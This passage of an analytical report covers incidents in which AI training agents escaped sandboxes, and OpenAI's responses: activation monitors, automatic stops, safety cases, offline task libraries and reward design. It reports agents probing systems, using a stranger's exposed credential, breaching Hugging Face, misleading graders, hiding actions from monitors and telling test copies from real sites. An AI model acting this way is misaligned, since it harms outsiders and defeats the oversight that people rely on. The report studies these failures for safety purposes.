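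Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

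### Changes to deployment and the proposal for safety cases

The July agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its products. OpenAI later ran preliminary tests of one of these safeguards, a model that checks risky actions, on records of the intrusion. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt examined.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors that need little computing power examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the agents. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test probably favours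 the system, because OpenAI had already used its investigation of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

In September, the monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the case soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

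On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader procedure, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that AI developers should be able to justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and it counted training as development. OpenAI's proposal goes some way towards this, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

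Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. Their performance reviews would cover the safety case and the response to any incident, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). OpenAI has since made attacks by its own agents part of the evidence for a safety case.

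As an invented example, the main claim in the case for one run might be that no agent can affect a system outside the company. The developer would support it with evidence that every task has a working solution, that teams of agents failed to get out, that monitors caught violations planted by staff, and that the automatic stop worked when somebody tested it last week. The September incident would have contradicted the last piece of evidence and possibly the first. Writing such an argument helps because somebody has to check the parts that everyone assumes are working.

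A safety case is harder to write for training than for an aircraft. An aircraft's design is fixed when the regulator reads the case, but a model changes with every update, so evidence about its behaviour may be out of date within days. The case therefore has to rest mostly on containment and monitoring, which is also how OpenAI describes its approach to the research stage. A safety case would not replace a Reward Report unless it also recorded what each grader rewards and which alternatives the designers rejected. The managers with a veto also work for the company, which loses money when a run stops.

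### Offline tasks need offline solutions

By cutting off the internet for all frontier training, OpenAI could create many more impossible tasks like the spreadsheet task in May. According to OpenAI's own record, that task became impossible because OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, and the agent responded by probing the systems it could still reach.

Restoring internet access would not necessarily solve the problem. On 13 May, an agent with approved web access failed to find a protein file it needed through ordinary searches, and then used a stranger's exposed credential to keep looking. The agent without internet access was also missing a file that its task required. The September agent was in a similar position because its search tool had returned nothing useful, although it is unclear whether the stored pages contained the answer.

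Small gaps in an offline library add up quickly. Suppose a research task needs five web pages, and each has a 98 per cent chance of being in the library. The chance that all five are there is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

so about one task in ten is impossible, even though the library looks nearly complete. In a run of a million attempts, that would be about 100,000 attempts at tasks with no honest solution.

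The remedy is to write tasks from the stored pages, so that each one has an answer there. But an agent trained only on questions that have answers may learn that an answer always exists, and keep searching when a customer asks for something that nobody has published. So the developer should also include some tasks that it knows have no answer, and reward the agent for saying so.

### Is better engineering enough?

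Engineers have a good case for treating the incidents as a problem of faulty environments. In July, agents used the message board mainly when working on tasks that no model had solved, and they could cooperate because they shared a store. Attacks were far rarer in later tests that used a product's harness. Blocking an agent's access to a stranger's server keeps the agent from damaging it, whatever training has taught the agent to do. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* described sandboxing as harder than it sounds but still tractable.

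The September incident shows that containment can fail even after work to improve it. It happened after two months of such work, in an environment that was meant to be offline. Large training runs also make it likely that a very rare failure will happen at least once. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping, and the attempts are independent, a run of a million attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape. OpenAI itself has concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

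Companies train these agents for customers to use on the real internet, so containment during training protects outsiders only until release. After that, outsiders' safety depends on what the agent learned and on the product's safeguards. Those safeguards seem to work well in OpenAI's tests, but a customer may remove some of them or instruct the agent never to give up.

### Does the reward have to change?

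On this view, training will keep producing the same habits as long as a grader checks only the finished work and ignores harm to strangers. OpenAI found in its training records that cheating and probing had increased, which supports this view.

Offline training partly answers the usual objection that a grader cannot measure harm to strangers because the evidence is on those people's computers. If the "stranger's" server is a copy that the developer owns, the grader can read the server's records and withhold reward from any agent that entered without permission. OpenAI appears to be moving in this direction. It is developing environments that teach models to stay within their task and permissions even after they discover exposed credentials, new tools or persuasive agents.

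This is probably the most promising of the changes, because it makes the reward depend for the first time on how the agent treats outsiders. But the grader will still cover only the outsiders that the developer thought to invent. Agents may also learn to recognise the copies. Some of the agents that Trajectory Labs tested in October realised they were using a copy of Epoch AI's site and went looking for the real one. An agent that learned to respect only copies would get full reward in training without becoming any safer.

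### Should anyone build these agents yet?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argued that governments should, for now, prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long horizons, and should track the resources needed to make them. Such an agent has a reason to secure its future reward against anyone who might withhold it, including the people in charge of it. Testers can find out whether it would do so only by giving it an opportunity. A real opportunity makes the test dangerous, but a capable enough agent may notice that an opportunity is fake and behave well until it gets a real one.

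Several events since then fit the argument well. OpenAI's July evaluation, a safety test, harmed another company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways when employees used it, and that the tests before deployment had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model had also become more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and they found that this explained part of the improvement.

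Tests can still be informative without being dangerous, at least for now. Trajectory Labs' fake control exposed a dangerous habit without putting any outsider at risk. The July agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They tried to mislead the automatic grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. There is also no good evidence that any of them were pursuing reward far into the future rather than trying to pass the task in front of them. A run lasting several days is different from a reward with a long horizon, and a law would have to define which it restricts.

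These replies depend on how capable current models are, so they get weaker as models improve. Cohen and colleagues wrote about agents that can reliably tell a test from the real thing, and a less capable agent being fooled by a fake control does not refute their argument. But banning these agents, as they propose, would mean losing tools that are valuable for research and programming because they persist over long tasks. A country that banned them would also want to know that others had done the same.

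OpenAI has moved some way towards the position of Cohen and colleagues. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary dated 1 December, the company proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards work before pushing models past agreed limits. It argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open the threshold and what a developer would have to do to pass. Cohen and colleagues would object that, for a capable enough agent, no test could safely show that the safeguards work.
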